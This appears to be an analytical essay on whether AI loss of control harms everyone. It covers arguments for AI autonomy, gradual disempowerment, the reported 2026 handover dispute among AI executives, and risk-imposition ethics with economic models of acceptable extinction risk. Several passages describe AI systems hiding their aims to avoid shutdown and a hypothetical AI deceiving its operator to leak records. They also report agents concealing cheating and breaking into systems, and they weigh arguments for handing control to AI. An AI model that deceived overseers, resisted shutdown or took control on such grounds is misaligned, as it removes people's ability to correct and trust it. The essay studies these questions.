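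One reader of *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* doubted that what happened to the aristocrats would happen to humans. Industrial workers gained wealth by earning wages, but AI systems can be copied in huge numbers, so competition would push their wages down to the cost of running them. Most people would also prefer a system that does what they intend. Humans start out with all the wealth, so they might keep it. This economic prediction doesn't affect whether peaceful disempowerment would be bad if it happened.

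Barnett also makes a practical argument in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). He reasons that an AI system whose aims differ from its developers' will hide those aims if it expects that revealing them would get it modified or shut down. If the law let it own property and make contracts, it could pursue many aims openly. A system of roughly human ability that aimed to acquire as many paperclips as possible would do better to buy them than to steal them, because theft could get it deactivated.

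A critic answered that AI systems would still have reasons to cheat, whatever the law allowed. Suppose one could double its wealth by secretly releasing a pandemic, with a 40% chance of getting caught. Even if getting caught cost it everything, its expected wealth would still be 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times what it began with. Barnett conceded that some systems would want to break the rules, whatever they were, but thought they would be a small minority. The critic thought a small minority would be enough to cause a disaster. Both wanted to avoid the same violent outcome but disagreed about whether freedom or tight control would make it less likely.

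### Which humans?

Even people who give AI systems no moral weight may doubt that human control would make the future good. An AI system that perfectly obeys a tyrant is still under human control. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* (2024) cites factory farming as evidence of humanity's record of unnecessary harm, and questions whether current processes put the wisest and most moral people in charge.

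Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* takes this worry much further by applying to humans Yudkowsky's argument that slightly different values would make the future almost worthless. That argument rests partly on a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Two goals may lead to the same choices in ordinary life but to different ones when someone pursues one of the goals to an extreme. The invented scores below show how this might happen with two people, one who values pleasure and one who values achievement.

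| Outcome | Score for pleasure | Score for achievement |
|---|---|---|
| A poor country stays poor | 2 | 2 |
| The country grows rich | 7 | 6 |
| A machine fills the universe with whatever maximises pleasure | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| A machine fills the universe with whatever maximises achievement | 0 | 1,000,000 |

The two people would vote the same way on economic growth, but if either controlled a machine that could rearrange the universe, the other would get nothing.

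Carlsmith borrows a similar contrast from the writer Scott Alexander. A utilitarian and a religious believer both approve of giving to charity, but Alexander suggests that, taken to extremes, utilitarianism might recommend covering the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality might recommend spending all our time in giant cubes of semiprecious stone, singing praises.

Yudkowsky's examples of a ruined future include a perfect experience repeated endlessly, and people living in machines that give them wonderful experiences with no contact with reality. Some of Carlsmith's friends endorse values that would accept these futures. If Yudkowsky is right, and they would still endorse those values after careful thought, these friends are "paperclippers" relative to him, a term from a standard example of an AI that turns everything into paperclips.

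One reply is that people would agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects early AI minds to be made of improvised, conflicting parts, and to be capable of ending up with almost any values as they resolve those conflicts. Carlsmith thinks this describes human minds rather well too. Much of what people want is also partial, in that Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally.

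Supporters of the shared-harm view who rely on Yudkowsky's premise therefore face a dilemma. If small differences in values ruin the future, keeping AI under human control does not save it, because the values of the humans in control will differ from everyone else's. Those humans could be an elected government, a company's founders or a dictator. If small differences are tolerable, some AI systems with values close to human ones might be tolerable rulers too.

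Carlsmith himself thinks many humans would do far better than a paperclip machine, both in not killing everyone and in making the future pleasant to live in. He is also wary of judging people, or AI systems, by what they would do with unlimited power, since humans have always had different values and have lived together partly by making sure nobody gets that much power. He would treat alignment more as a question about the balance of power. But he warns that several competing AI systems would not solve the problem if none of them cared about humans, who might be too weak to bargain with them.

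A commenter on the essay suspected that the general argument proves too much. If adding powerful agents with different values always makes things worse for those already here, then ordinary population growth should be bad for everyone alive. The commenter did not think Earth would be a better place to live with 800 million people than with 8 billion, even though each person would have more relative power. How dangerous other agents are depends on how much their values differ, whether they are inclined to fight, and whether they form a coalition against humans.

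### Losing power slowly, or giving it away

People could also lose power without any AI system seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines how small improvements in AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and states. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice lose some of their force, and people lose the influence that comes from being needed. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep them content, but it would have less of one if AI systems did the work and the fighting.

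For decades, this process might look just like Barnett's peaceful disempowerment, since in both, humans' share of wealth and power shrinks without violence. Barnett thinks individual humans could prosper under it, while Kulveit and colleagues treat it as an existential risk. Much of the disagreement is about whether people who have lost their power can keep their wealth and legal rights. The rest is about values, since a comfortable but powerless humanity could satisfy someone who cares only about welfare but not someone who cares about self-government.

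The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears a loss of understanding more than a loss of formal power. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his worry that within five to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People might still hold elections but have little idea what they were voting on.

In a voluntary handover, people choose to let AI systems make important decisions. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* separates cases by who hands them over. A company might let AI systems run its research or its dealings with governments, and a government, a group of governments or humanity as a whole might do something similar. If the AI systems performed well, keeping humans able to do the same work would start to seem like a waste of money. People might then lose the ability to take the decisions back, even though nothing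 had gone wrong.

Whether a handover counts as loss of control depends on whether the definition includes ceding control passively. When everyone agrees to a handover, the AI systems are not at first acting against anyone's wishes, but they would be if people later changed their minds and the systems did not give control back. If a company hands over decisions that affect the whole world, the handover is voluntary only for the company.

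People also disagree about smaller cases, such as an AI system that deceives someone to prevent a wrong. Suppose a company tells a system to delete records showing that the company's factory has poisoned a river. The system says it has deleted them, but keeps copies and sends them to a regulator. It has deceived the people responsible for it and acted against their wishes. A consequentialist might approve, while someone who thinks lying is always wrong might say the system should have openly refused.

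People who applaud this deception could still want developers to train systems never to deceive their operators. The records might come from a safety drill, or the system might have misread them. Nobody knows how to build a system that deceives its operators only when it is right. People who disagree about whether this deception was bad can therefore still agree on a rule against deception, because they distrust the system's judgement.

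### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies began arguing publicly about voluntary handover in late 2026. In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard about what he called the industry's "silent consensus", the assumption that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) that he thought people shared this assumption because they found the outcome inevitable, not because they thought it was good. On November 18, OpenAI published an adapted version of the lecture, Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), as a statement of his own views.

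A week later, Axios published Mills (2026), *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Unnamed sources told Mills that many people at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, believed humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. They reason that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it do so is irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if the evidence shows that the cars are safer than human drivers.

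Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said of safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

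Executives at other companies had already spoken against handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. According to Castro, he argued that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which may be efficient but deprives people of self-determination. Axios stood by its report. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.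 Amodei added that society might need to limit how independently AI systems build their successors.

He also accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans.

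Altman's and Amodei's public positions are closer than their quarrel suggests. Amodei called a gradual handover to AI a "terrible idea", and Altman had used the same words that month. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, doubts that Amodei meant it, and thinks it is reasonable to infer from his writing that he supports handover. Williams also thinks that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier statements, but is more troubled that nobody seems to have a workable alternative to handover except not building superintelligent AI.

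Other people openly favour handover. Teslo quotes Scott Alexander as saying that he would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction, and humanity's, if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. An employee of a large AI company told her that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome but the only one he could foresee, and much better than everyone dying. Only Alexander's position supports the contested-harm view. The employee expects humanity to lose control whether or not that is good, so he could accept the whole case against it. Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity would come in.

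### What almost everyone still condemns

Supporters of the shared-harm view can answer that none of these people defends a violent takeover that nobody agreed to. Alexander requires that the AI be fully aligned. Barnett says he would not call disempowerment peaceful if AI systems stole humanity's wealth or heated the atmosphere until everyone died. A few people would accept the killing for the sake of better successors or an end to suffering. Agreement that the outcomes are bad weakens as they become milder.

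| Outcome | Who might not think it bad |
|---|---|
| AI systems kill everyone | Some negative utilitarians, and people who would accept the deaths to get better successors |
| AI systems seize power and keep people alive against their will | People who think AI rulers would govern much better than humans |
| Humans gradually lose influence but live comfortably | People who value welfare or AI autonomy more than human self-government |
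| People hand over decisions and cannot take them back | People who trust the AI systems to decide well |
| An AI system deceives its operator to stop a crime | Many people, depending on the crime |

The view that everyone is harmed is well supported for the first row and fairly well supported for the second, where most people would object to the lack of consent even if the new rulers were kind. From the third row on, whether the outcome is bad depends on one's values.

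Much of the research on loss of control aims to prevent the outcomes in the first two rows. Researchers cannot observe a takeover, so they study warning signs, such as AI systems that deceive evaluators, resist shutdown or copy themselves to other servers. Such behaviour need not harm anyone when it occurs. OpenAI's agents hid their cheating and broke into other systems in 2026. This did not have to be a catastrophe under any value system to alarm people, because more capable agents that behaved the same way might cause one.

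Whether everyone can agree on this research therefore depends on how likely the warning signs are to lead to disaster. Someone who thinks deception in tests is likely to lead to takeover can say everyone should want to prevent it, but someone who thinks the link is weak will see researchers training AI systems to obey their owners, which is good or bad depending on who the owners are. The same methods work in both cases, so an off switch that could stop an AI system from seizing a country's weapons could also stop the port system from feeding the starving province.

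## The case that accepting a risk is a choice about who bears it

Someone can believe that an AI takeover would be equally terrible for everyone and still think it unfair for a company to risk one. A company that releases a powerful AI system chooses some chance of a takeover together with some chance of large benefits, and those benefits may go mostly to some people and hardly at all to others. The distributive-risk view starts from this possible inequality.

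### Two groups facing the same catastrophe

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release an AI system, and release carries a 5% chance of a catastrophe in which everyone loses 100. If there is no catastrophe, the company's owners gain 10 each and outsiders gain 1 each, perhaps through cheaper services. The two groups are equally large, and everyone stays at 0 if the company doesn't release the system.

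| | Owners | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (5% chance) | −100 | −100 |
| All goes well (95% chance) | +10 | +1 |
| Prospect before the release | +4.5 | −4.05 |

The last row is the sum of the results, each weighted by its probability. For owners it is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and for outsiders it is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05. The owners have a reason to go ahead and the outsiders have a reason to object, even though they agree on how bad the catastrophe would be and how likely it is.

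A choice can be judged *ex ante*, by each person's prospects beforehand, or *ex post*, by how things turn out. If the catastrophe happens, the two groups are equal ex post, because everyone has lost 100. People who say that loss of control would harm everyone are right about that comparison. But the company has to decide before anybody knows the outcome, when one group expects to gain and the other to lose.

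The owners could change this by sharing their gain, promising each outsider a payment t if all goes well. Outsiders then have a reason to accept if 0.95 × (1 + t) is at least 5, which requires a payment of at least about 4.26. Owners still come out ahead if t is below about 4.74, so any payment between those figures gives both groups a reason to accept. Without such a payment, nobody can assume that the outsiders would agree, even if the owners could afford to pay them.

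The outsiders also have to trust the promise. If the owners offer the most they can afford, outsiders must be at least 90% sure of receiving it before the gamble is worth taking. That much confidence may be hard to justify when the people making the promise will control a very powerful AI system by the time payment is due.

### Adding up everyone's gains and losses

*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) describes the dominant rule in professional risk analysis, which is that imposing a risk is acceptable if the total benefits outweigh the total harms, each weighted by its probability. In the example, the total is 4.5 − 4.05 = +0.45 for each pair of people, so under this rule the company may release the system without paying the outsiders anything.

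Whether the rule permits the release depends on how many people are in each group. If there are more than about 1.1 outsiders for every owner, the total becomes negative and the rule forbids it. Outsiders far outnumber people who own part of an AI company, so a company that relied on this rule would have to show that its system offered outsiders much more than 1.

Hansson objects that the rule ignores who benefits and who bears the risk. In one example, a polluting factory's economic benefits to Sweden outweigh the total damage to health. The people living next to it bear all of the health risk and receive only a small part of the benefits, but the factory is still acceptable under the rule. In another example, gas is leaking inside a chemical plant. The manager can send in a repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a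 0.1% chance of dying. Releasing the gas would kill ten people on average, so under the rule the manager should send in the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse because sending the repairman in would be unfair to him.

The rule has a good defence in ordinary cases. If compulsory seat belts would cut expected deaths from 400 to 300 a year, a government that requires them can be fairly sure of saving about 100 people every year, because chance variations even out over thousands of accidents. But Hansson points out that this evening out does not happen with a nuclear war or a major ecological threat to human life. The same is true of an AI takeover, because people would not get to make the later decisions over which good and bad outcomes could even out.

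### Asking permission

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines riding in a taxi with two close family members. A bridge ahead has started to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would say no, because the jump would save only five minutes and carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

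Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether OpenAI should release GPT-5, which was not yet out when he wrote. He notes three differences. The passenger knows the probability of a crash, while nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. The stakes are far higher with AI, which might do much more good but might also end eight billion lives. The driver asks permission, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the people whose lives he may be risking. Häggström thinks each difference gives Altman a stronger duty to hold back than the driver has. The higher stakes support this conclusion least clearly, because larger benefits are also a reason to accept more risk.

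The taxi case is easy because everyone in the car gets the same trivial benefit. If each of them has 40 years left to live, a 1% chance of death shortens each person's life by 146 days on average, to save five minutes. Suppose instead that a stranger in the taxi is having a heart attack, and that reaching the hospital five minutes sooner would raise his chance of survival by ten percentage points. He has a good reason to want the driver to jump, while the others may still want to wait, even though they all agree that a crash would be dreadful.

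Häggström also cites the first nuclear test, in 1945, as a precedent. Before the test, some physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them looked into it and thought this very unlikely, but they wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". The project went ahead with the test anyway. We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge did not. Everyone's survival does not by itself justify their decision, just as an engineer who sends a heavy load over a bridge with a 50% chance of collapse is not right to do so merely because the bridge holds.

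One response is to forbid exposing people to a risk without their consent. This would stop the company in the example, because the outsiders would refuse. But it would also let any resident of a town stop everyone else from driving there, since each driver slightly raises the resident's chance of being run over. Hansson says that people could all block one another this way, creating "a society of stalemates".

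*A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* considers two ways to keep a right against risk without banning ordinary life. The right could apply only above some probability, or people could be allowed to infringe it but owe compensation. Both have serious practical problems, and the paper concludes that the objection seems fatal unless someone can explain where the threshold lies. The philosopher Robert Nozick saw that this is hard in a tradition that counts stealing a penny as a violation of someone's rights, because it is difficult to say why a small chance of killing them should not count too.

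Still, the trouble with cars does little to justify a 5% chance of catastrophe. Hansson reports that the most common proposed thresholds for concern about a risk of death are one in 100,000 and one in a million, and that proposals above one in 10,000 are hard to find. A 5% chance is 500 times higher than one in 10,000. Hansson presents these figures as a record of what people accept and says they are not objective limits.

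Häggström agrees that individual consent cannot work for projects that affect everyone, because giving each person a veto would make such projects impossible, and without a veto people cannot opt out. He wants democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In August 2025 he saw neither condition being met.

A vote would make the decision more legitimate, but it would not remove the conflict between the groups. If owners made up 60% of the voters, they could approve the release and leave the other 40% with a prospect of −4.05. Voters in one country also cannot consent on behalf of people in another, who would die too if the gamble failed.

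Some philosophers ask what people would agree to if they did not know which position they would occupy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) contrasts two answers. John Harsanyi assumed that people would see their chance of landing in each group as equal to its share of the population, and would choose the best average prospect. In the example, an even chance of being an owner or an outsider is worth (4.5 − 4.05)/2 = +0.225, so people would accept the risk. John Rawls thought that they would make the worst position as good as possible. An outsider's prospect is −4.05 if the company goes ahead and 0 if it does not, so on that rule people would refuse. Whether everyone would consent therefore depends on the choice of rule, which evidence about AI cannot settle.

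### Paying people who bear the risk

If the company cannot get everyone's consent, it might still owe them money. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path and loses an arm when a part falls off an aeroplane. Ten million people live under flight paths without benefiting from air travel, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury over a lifetime, so about ten of them will be hurt.

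Endörfer works within contractualism, a moral theory on which conduct is acceptable only if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would permit it. Each person's objection counts separately, so a million small conveniences do not add up to outweigh one person's death. Contractualists who judge ex ante consider Jeb's objection weak, since his chance of injury was tiny when people decided to allow flying. Those who judge ex post give his injury its full weight, because someone was almost certain to suffer it. They would forbid flying unless the victims received enough compensation.

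An airline could compensate people like Jeb by giving each of the ten million people 50 cents in advance, or by giving $500,000 to each person who gets hurt. Either costs about $5 million. Each person's expected payment is 50 cents either way, so a contractualist who judges only ex ante has no reason to insist on the larger payment afterwards. Endörfer thinks this view is callous, because it would let the airline tell a man who has lost his arm that he has already had his 50 cents.

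If the harm is extinction, only the callous option is available. Nozick defined full compensation as whatever leaves a person no worse off than if the harmful act had never happened, and nobody can compensate the dead in that way. An advance payment of at least 4.05 to each outsider in the example could in theory satisfy them, but as with the 50 cents, nobody would receive anything more if the catastrophe occurred. Milder losses of control might leave people alive to receive money, but the company might have none left, or might be unable to enforce a contract against the systems that took it.

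*Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* argues from harms like these for a stricter rule, that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm nobody can repair. This rule would forbid the release at 5%. It would also forbid driving if applied without exceptions, because nobody can repair a road death. It therefore needs a threshold as much as the consent rule does.

The ex post approach also gives an odd result for AI. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable when it is almost certain that at least one person will suffer it. Falling aeroplane parts meet this test because ten million people face the risk separately. In the AI example, everyone faces the same 5% risk together, so there is a 95% chance that nobody gets hurt. The harm is therefore not foreseeable in his sense, and he allows that even an ex post contractualist might discount it. An approach that would require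 grounding aeroplanes to protect ten people could thus be more lenient towards a gamble with everyone's life. Judged ex ante, however, an outsider's objection to the AI system is much stronger than Jeb's objection to flying, because a 5% risk is 50,000 times as large as a one-in-a-million risk.

Compensation also requires someone who owes it. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable. One category is wilful indifference, in which a system's creators knowingly allow widespread harm as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence. Releasing a system despite a known 5% risk seems to belong there, and the company would be an obvious target for claims. In another category, nobody in particular is responsible. Critch and Russell imagine competing companies automating their management one after another, until the automated firms trade mostly with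 each other and no longer need people. By the time these firms start using up farmland and drinking water, nobody can shut them down. Each company added only a little to the danger, so it is hard to say which of them should have paid, or whom an outsider should have asked to stop.

### A fair share of the benefits

Hansson looks for a rule that protects individuals without giving everyone a veto over risks. He begins with a right not to be put at risk by other people, and asks when someone may override it. Requiring that each risk benefit the person who faces it would ban nearly all technology. For example, a stranger's driving endangers a person without benefiting her. But she may drive too, and for her the freedom to drive may outweigh the danger from other drivers.

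People can also trade different kinds of risk. Someone might live near a factory whose product she never uses, and buy another product from a factory that pollutes someone else's neighbourhood. Each factory on its own puts its neighbours at risk for other people's benefit, but she may gain from an economy that includes both. Hansson considers allowing a risk whenever it is part of a social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed to it.

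Hansson finds this rule too weak. In a two-class society, one class might lead protected lives while the other did all the dangerous work and was only slightly better off than it would be outside society. The rule would permit this because both classes would benefit. Hansson therefore adds that the system must be equitable, which gives each person a claim to a fair share of the advantages.

The groups could agree that the owners should pay and still argue about how much. In the example, a payment of 4.27 would just satisfy the weaker rule, but outsiders would gain almost nothing on average and owners would keep nearly all of the net benefit. A payment of 4.5 would leave everyone with 5.5 if all went well and give both groups the same expected gain of 0.225. If outsiders were poorer to begin with, a prioritarian might want the owners to pay even more, up to the 4.74 they can afford.

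An AI company could try to meet Hansson's rule by giving the public a share of its profits, or by supporting taxes that would do so. Pointing to the benefits of other technologies would not be enough, because people would still have those if the company didn't take its risk. It would have to show that the people at risk benefited fairly from a set of arrangements that included the risk it was taking.

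Hansson's later method for analysing risks, set out in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018), sorts people by whether they face the risk, benefit from it or make the decision, and looks for ethically troubling combinations of these roles. An AI company's leaders have all three roles. Most other people face the risk and may benefit a little, but decide nothing. The leaders would die in the catastrophe too, but that may not stop them from taking the risk. In the example, the owners stand to lose exactly as much as the outsiders and still want to go ahead.

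### The same dispute over climate change

Climate change is a precedent for agreeing about a danger without agreeing about who should bear the burden of avoiding it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no reasonable doubt that people are changing the climate, or about the main causes and the overall nature of the risks. Nearly every government has joined the 1992 UN climate treaty, but they still argue about how fast each country should cut its emissions and how much richer countries should pay poorer ones.

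Suppose two countries with equal populations emit 900 and 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and both accept that their combined emissions must fall to 500 million. If each cuts by half, they will emit 450 and 50 million. If each person gets an equal allowance, each country gets 250 million, so the larger emitter has to cut by 72% while the smaller one can emit two and a half times as much as it does now. The smaller emitter may argue that the larger one has been polluting for a century and should get even less. Climate science can support the total of 500 million, but it can't determine how to divide that total between the countries.

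Countries that agreed to slow down AI would face similar arguments over whether the countries with the leading companies should stop first, whether others could catch up, and who should make up for delayed medicines or lost income.

The comparison is imperfect because global warming hurts some places more than others, so part of the climate dispute is about unequal harm, which human extinction would not involve. But even if warming threatened the two countries equally, they would still disagree about how to share the 500 million tonnes.

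### When every group would refuse

A supporter of the shared-harm view can reply that these conflicts arise only because the example sets the risk at 5%. Each group has a *risk cutoff*, the highest probability of catastrophe at which it would still prefer going ahead to holding back. For someone who would gain g if things went well and lose L in a catastrophe, the cutoff is g/(g + L). The cutoff is 10/110, or 9.1%, for owners and 1/101, or 1.0%, for outsiders. One owner and one outsider together would gain 11 or lose 200, so above 11/211, or 5.2%, the owners cannot afford a payment that would satisfy the outsiders.

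| Chance of catastrophe | Owners | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.0% | Accept | Accept |
| 1.0% to 5.2% | Accept | Accept only if the owners pay them enough |
| 5.2% to 9.1% | Accept if they don't have to pay | Refuse any payment the owners can afford |
| Above 9.1% | Refuse | Refuse |

In the last row, nobody has to choose between the groups to decide whether to take the gamble. If the true risk is 50%, it makes no difference how the company would have shared its profits. This is a strong reply for people who think building superintelligent AI with current methods would probably end in disaster. Häggström puts the present danger well into double-digit percentages, above both cutoffs in the example.

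A smaller benefit, like a higher risk, can lead both groups to refuse. If owners also stood to gain only 1, their cutoff would fall to 1.0% and both groups would refuse a 5% risk. But owners who stood to gain 100 would accept any risk below 50%, and a dying person who hoped for a cure might accept nearly as much. So whether anyone would take the gamble depends on how much people stand to gain, which economists have tried to estimate.

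Häggström discusses a similar number that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a person's "Faust parameter", the highest risk of extinction that person would accept from continued AI development. Aaronson gives his own as 2%, partly because he hopes that AI would protect people from other threats to their survival. Häggström does not give his, but he warns against applying such a figure to one product at a time. If every new model from every company were allowed a separate 2% risk, humanity's chance of survival would fall below half after 35 releases. If the limit applied to all models together, companies would have to divide it among themselves, and each would want a large share.

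Since nobody knows the probability, people also have to decide who should bear the harm if they are wrong. If an airline is unsure whether an engine is faulty, most people would rather it delayed the flight for nothing than took off with a broken engine. Häggström likewise thinks that AI developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a system. People may die from a risk they never agreed to if that requirement is too loose, whereas they wait longer for benefits they could have had safely if it is too strict.

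Supporters of the shared-harm view can also argue that research to reduce the danger avoids these disputes. Lowering the risk from 5% to 0.5% would raise the owners' expected gain to 9.45 and the outsiders' to about 0.5, so both groups would willingly go ahead without any payment. The conflict in the fairness case is harder to remove, because only perfect prediction or equal base rates would do it.

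Smaller improvements can have the opposite effect. Suppose the risk starts at 10%. The owners' prospect is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the company holds back and everyone stays at 0. If researchers then halve the risk, the owners' prospect rises to +4.5, the company releases the system without paying anyone, and the outsiders go from 0 to −4.05. The outsiders are in more danger than before, even though the system is safer, because the company would not have released the more dangerous version.

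## How much risk the economic models would accept

Economists estimate how much risk the benefits of AI would justify by imagining a planner who decides for all of humanity, knows the odds and wants people's lives to go as well as possible. The planners in these models all treat extinction as the loss of everything, but the highest risk they would accept ranges from about 0.001% to nearly 100%.

### A year of growth against a year of danger

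Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI system that makes everyone richer for as long as people use it but might kill them all. He asks how long a planner should keep it running. The answer depends on four quantities:

- c, consumption per person, or how much an average person spends on living in a year
- g, how fast c grows while the AI runs, which Jones sets at 10% a year (Americans have averaged 2% over the past 150 years)
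- δ, the chance in each year of use that the AI kills everyone
- v(c), the value of a year of life, counted in years of consumption

Economists estimate v(c) from how much money people want for taking a small risk of death. They put the value of a 40-year-old American's life at about $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, about six times the $40,000 an average American consumes, so v(c) is about 6.

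Suppose the planner is thinking of running the AI for one more year. Consumption rises by a fraction g, so for every year people go on living, they gain g years' worth of consumption. They also run a risk δ of losing each of those years, which are worth v(c) apiece. Continuing is worthwhile as long as g is greater than δ × v(c), or

v(c) < g/δ

Jones derives this from a formula for total welfare. After T years of use, people have a probability e^(−δT) of being alive and consume c = c₀e^(gT), where c₀ is what they consumed at the start. For simplicity, he supposes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that survivors then consume the same amount for ever. With N people and a discount rate ρ, expected welfare is

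e^(−δT) × N × u(c)/ρ

u(c) is the value of a year of life at consumption c, with death set at zero. N and ρ scale the total but do not affect the best choice of T. Running the AI slightly longer raises the total if g × u′(c)c/u(c) is greater than δ, where u′(c) is the value per unit of a little extra consumption. Since v(c) is defined as u(c)/(u′(c)c), this is the same condition as before.

With a 1% annual risk, another year of AI brings a gain of 10% of a year's consumption and an expected loss of 1% × 6, or 6%, so the planner should run it. With a 2% risk, the expected loss is 12%, so the planner should never switch it on. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the choice, and he thinks the true value could easily be either.

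If the planner switches the AI on, the best time to stop depends on a curvature parameter, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When someone's consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to half of what it was if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3. Rich people have less use for more money but just as much to lose by dying, so v(c) rises as people get richer, and faster when γ is high. At a 1% annual risk, g/δ is 10, so the planner stops once v(c) has risen from 6 to 10.

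| γ | Years of use | Consumption multiplies by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The AI is equally dangerous and productive in all three rows. A planner with a γ of 1 accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity in exchange for a 55-fold rise in living standards, three times the rise Americans have seen since 1870. A planner with a γ of 2 stops using the AI within five years.

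### Longer lives are worth more risk than money

In a second model, Jones replaces the annual danger with a one-time risk that everyone dies when people first adopt the AI. Consumption grows at 2% a year without AI and at 10% with it. The planner compares the value of the future without AI to its value if AI goes well, and the risk cutoff is

1 − (value without AI)/(value if AI goes well)

Jones also considers an AI that halves the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and an extreme case in which AI immediately gives people infinite consumption.

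| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In Jones's model, when γ is 2, a planner would refuse infinite wealth at an 8% risk because the value of a year of life has an upper limit. That value is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is set to 1. A year is therefore worth 6 now and could never be worth more than 7, however rich people became. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, the planner would accept up to a one-in-seven (14%) chance of losing 6 in order to gain 1. But ordinary growth would bring half of that gain anyway, after discounting, so the cutoff falls to 7.1%.

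When γ is 1 or less, there is no such ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain death in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values of γ above 1.

Extra years of life have no such ceiling. After discounting, the future in Jones's model amounts to 50 years of life for each person now alive if mortality stays at 1%, and about 67 if it halves. A planner could accept a 25% chance of losing the 67 and still expect 50, without counting any extra money. This 25% accounts for most of the 26.5% in the bottom row. Two people with the same values could therefore set cutoffs of 1.9% and 26.5% if one expects AI to deliver only growth and the other expects it to cure diseases too.

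Jones's planner also sees no difference between one person in ten dying and a one-in-ten chance that everybody dies, since each individual's risk is 10% either way. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths, and that their cutoffs might be lower than his.

### Bostrom's operation

A much longer life would justify taking a much larger risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within a century or so unless medicine improves dramatically. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view for the purposes of the paper and counts only people alive today.

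His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, Bostrom supposes that doctors could keep everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, around 0.07%. Someone who faced that risk every year would live for about 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

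(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%.

The cutoff is high almost entirely because of the assumed 1,400 years of remaining life. If superintelligence extended people's remaining lives from 40 years to only 60, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

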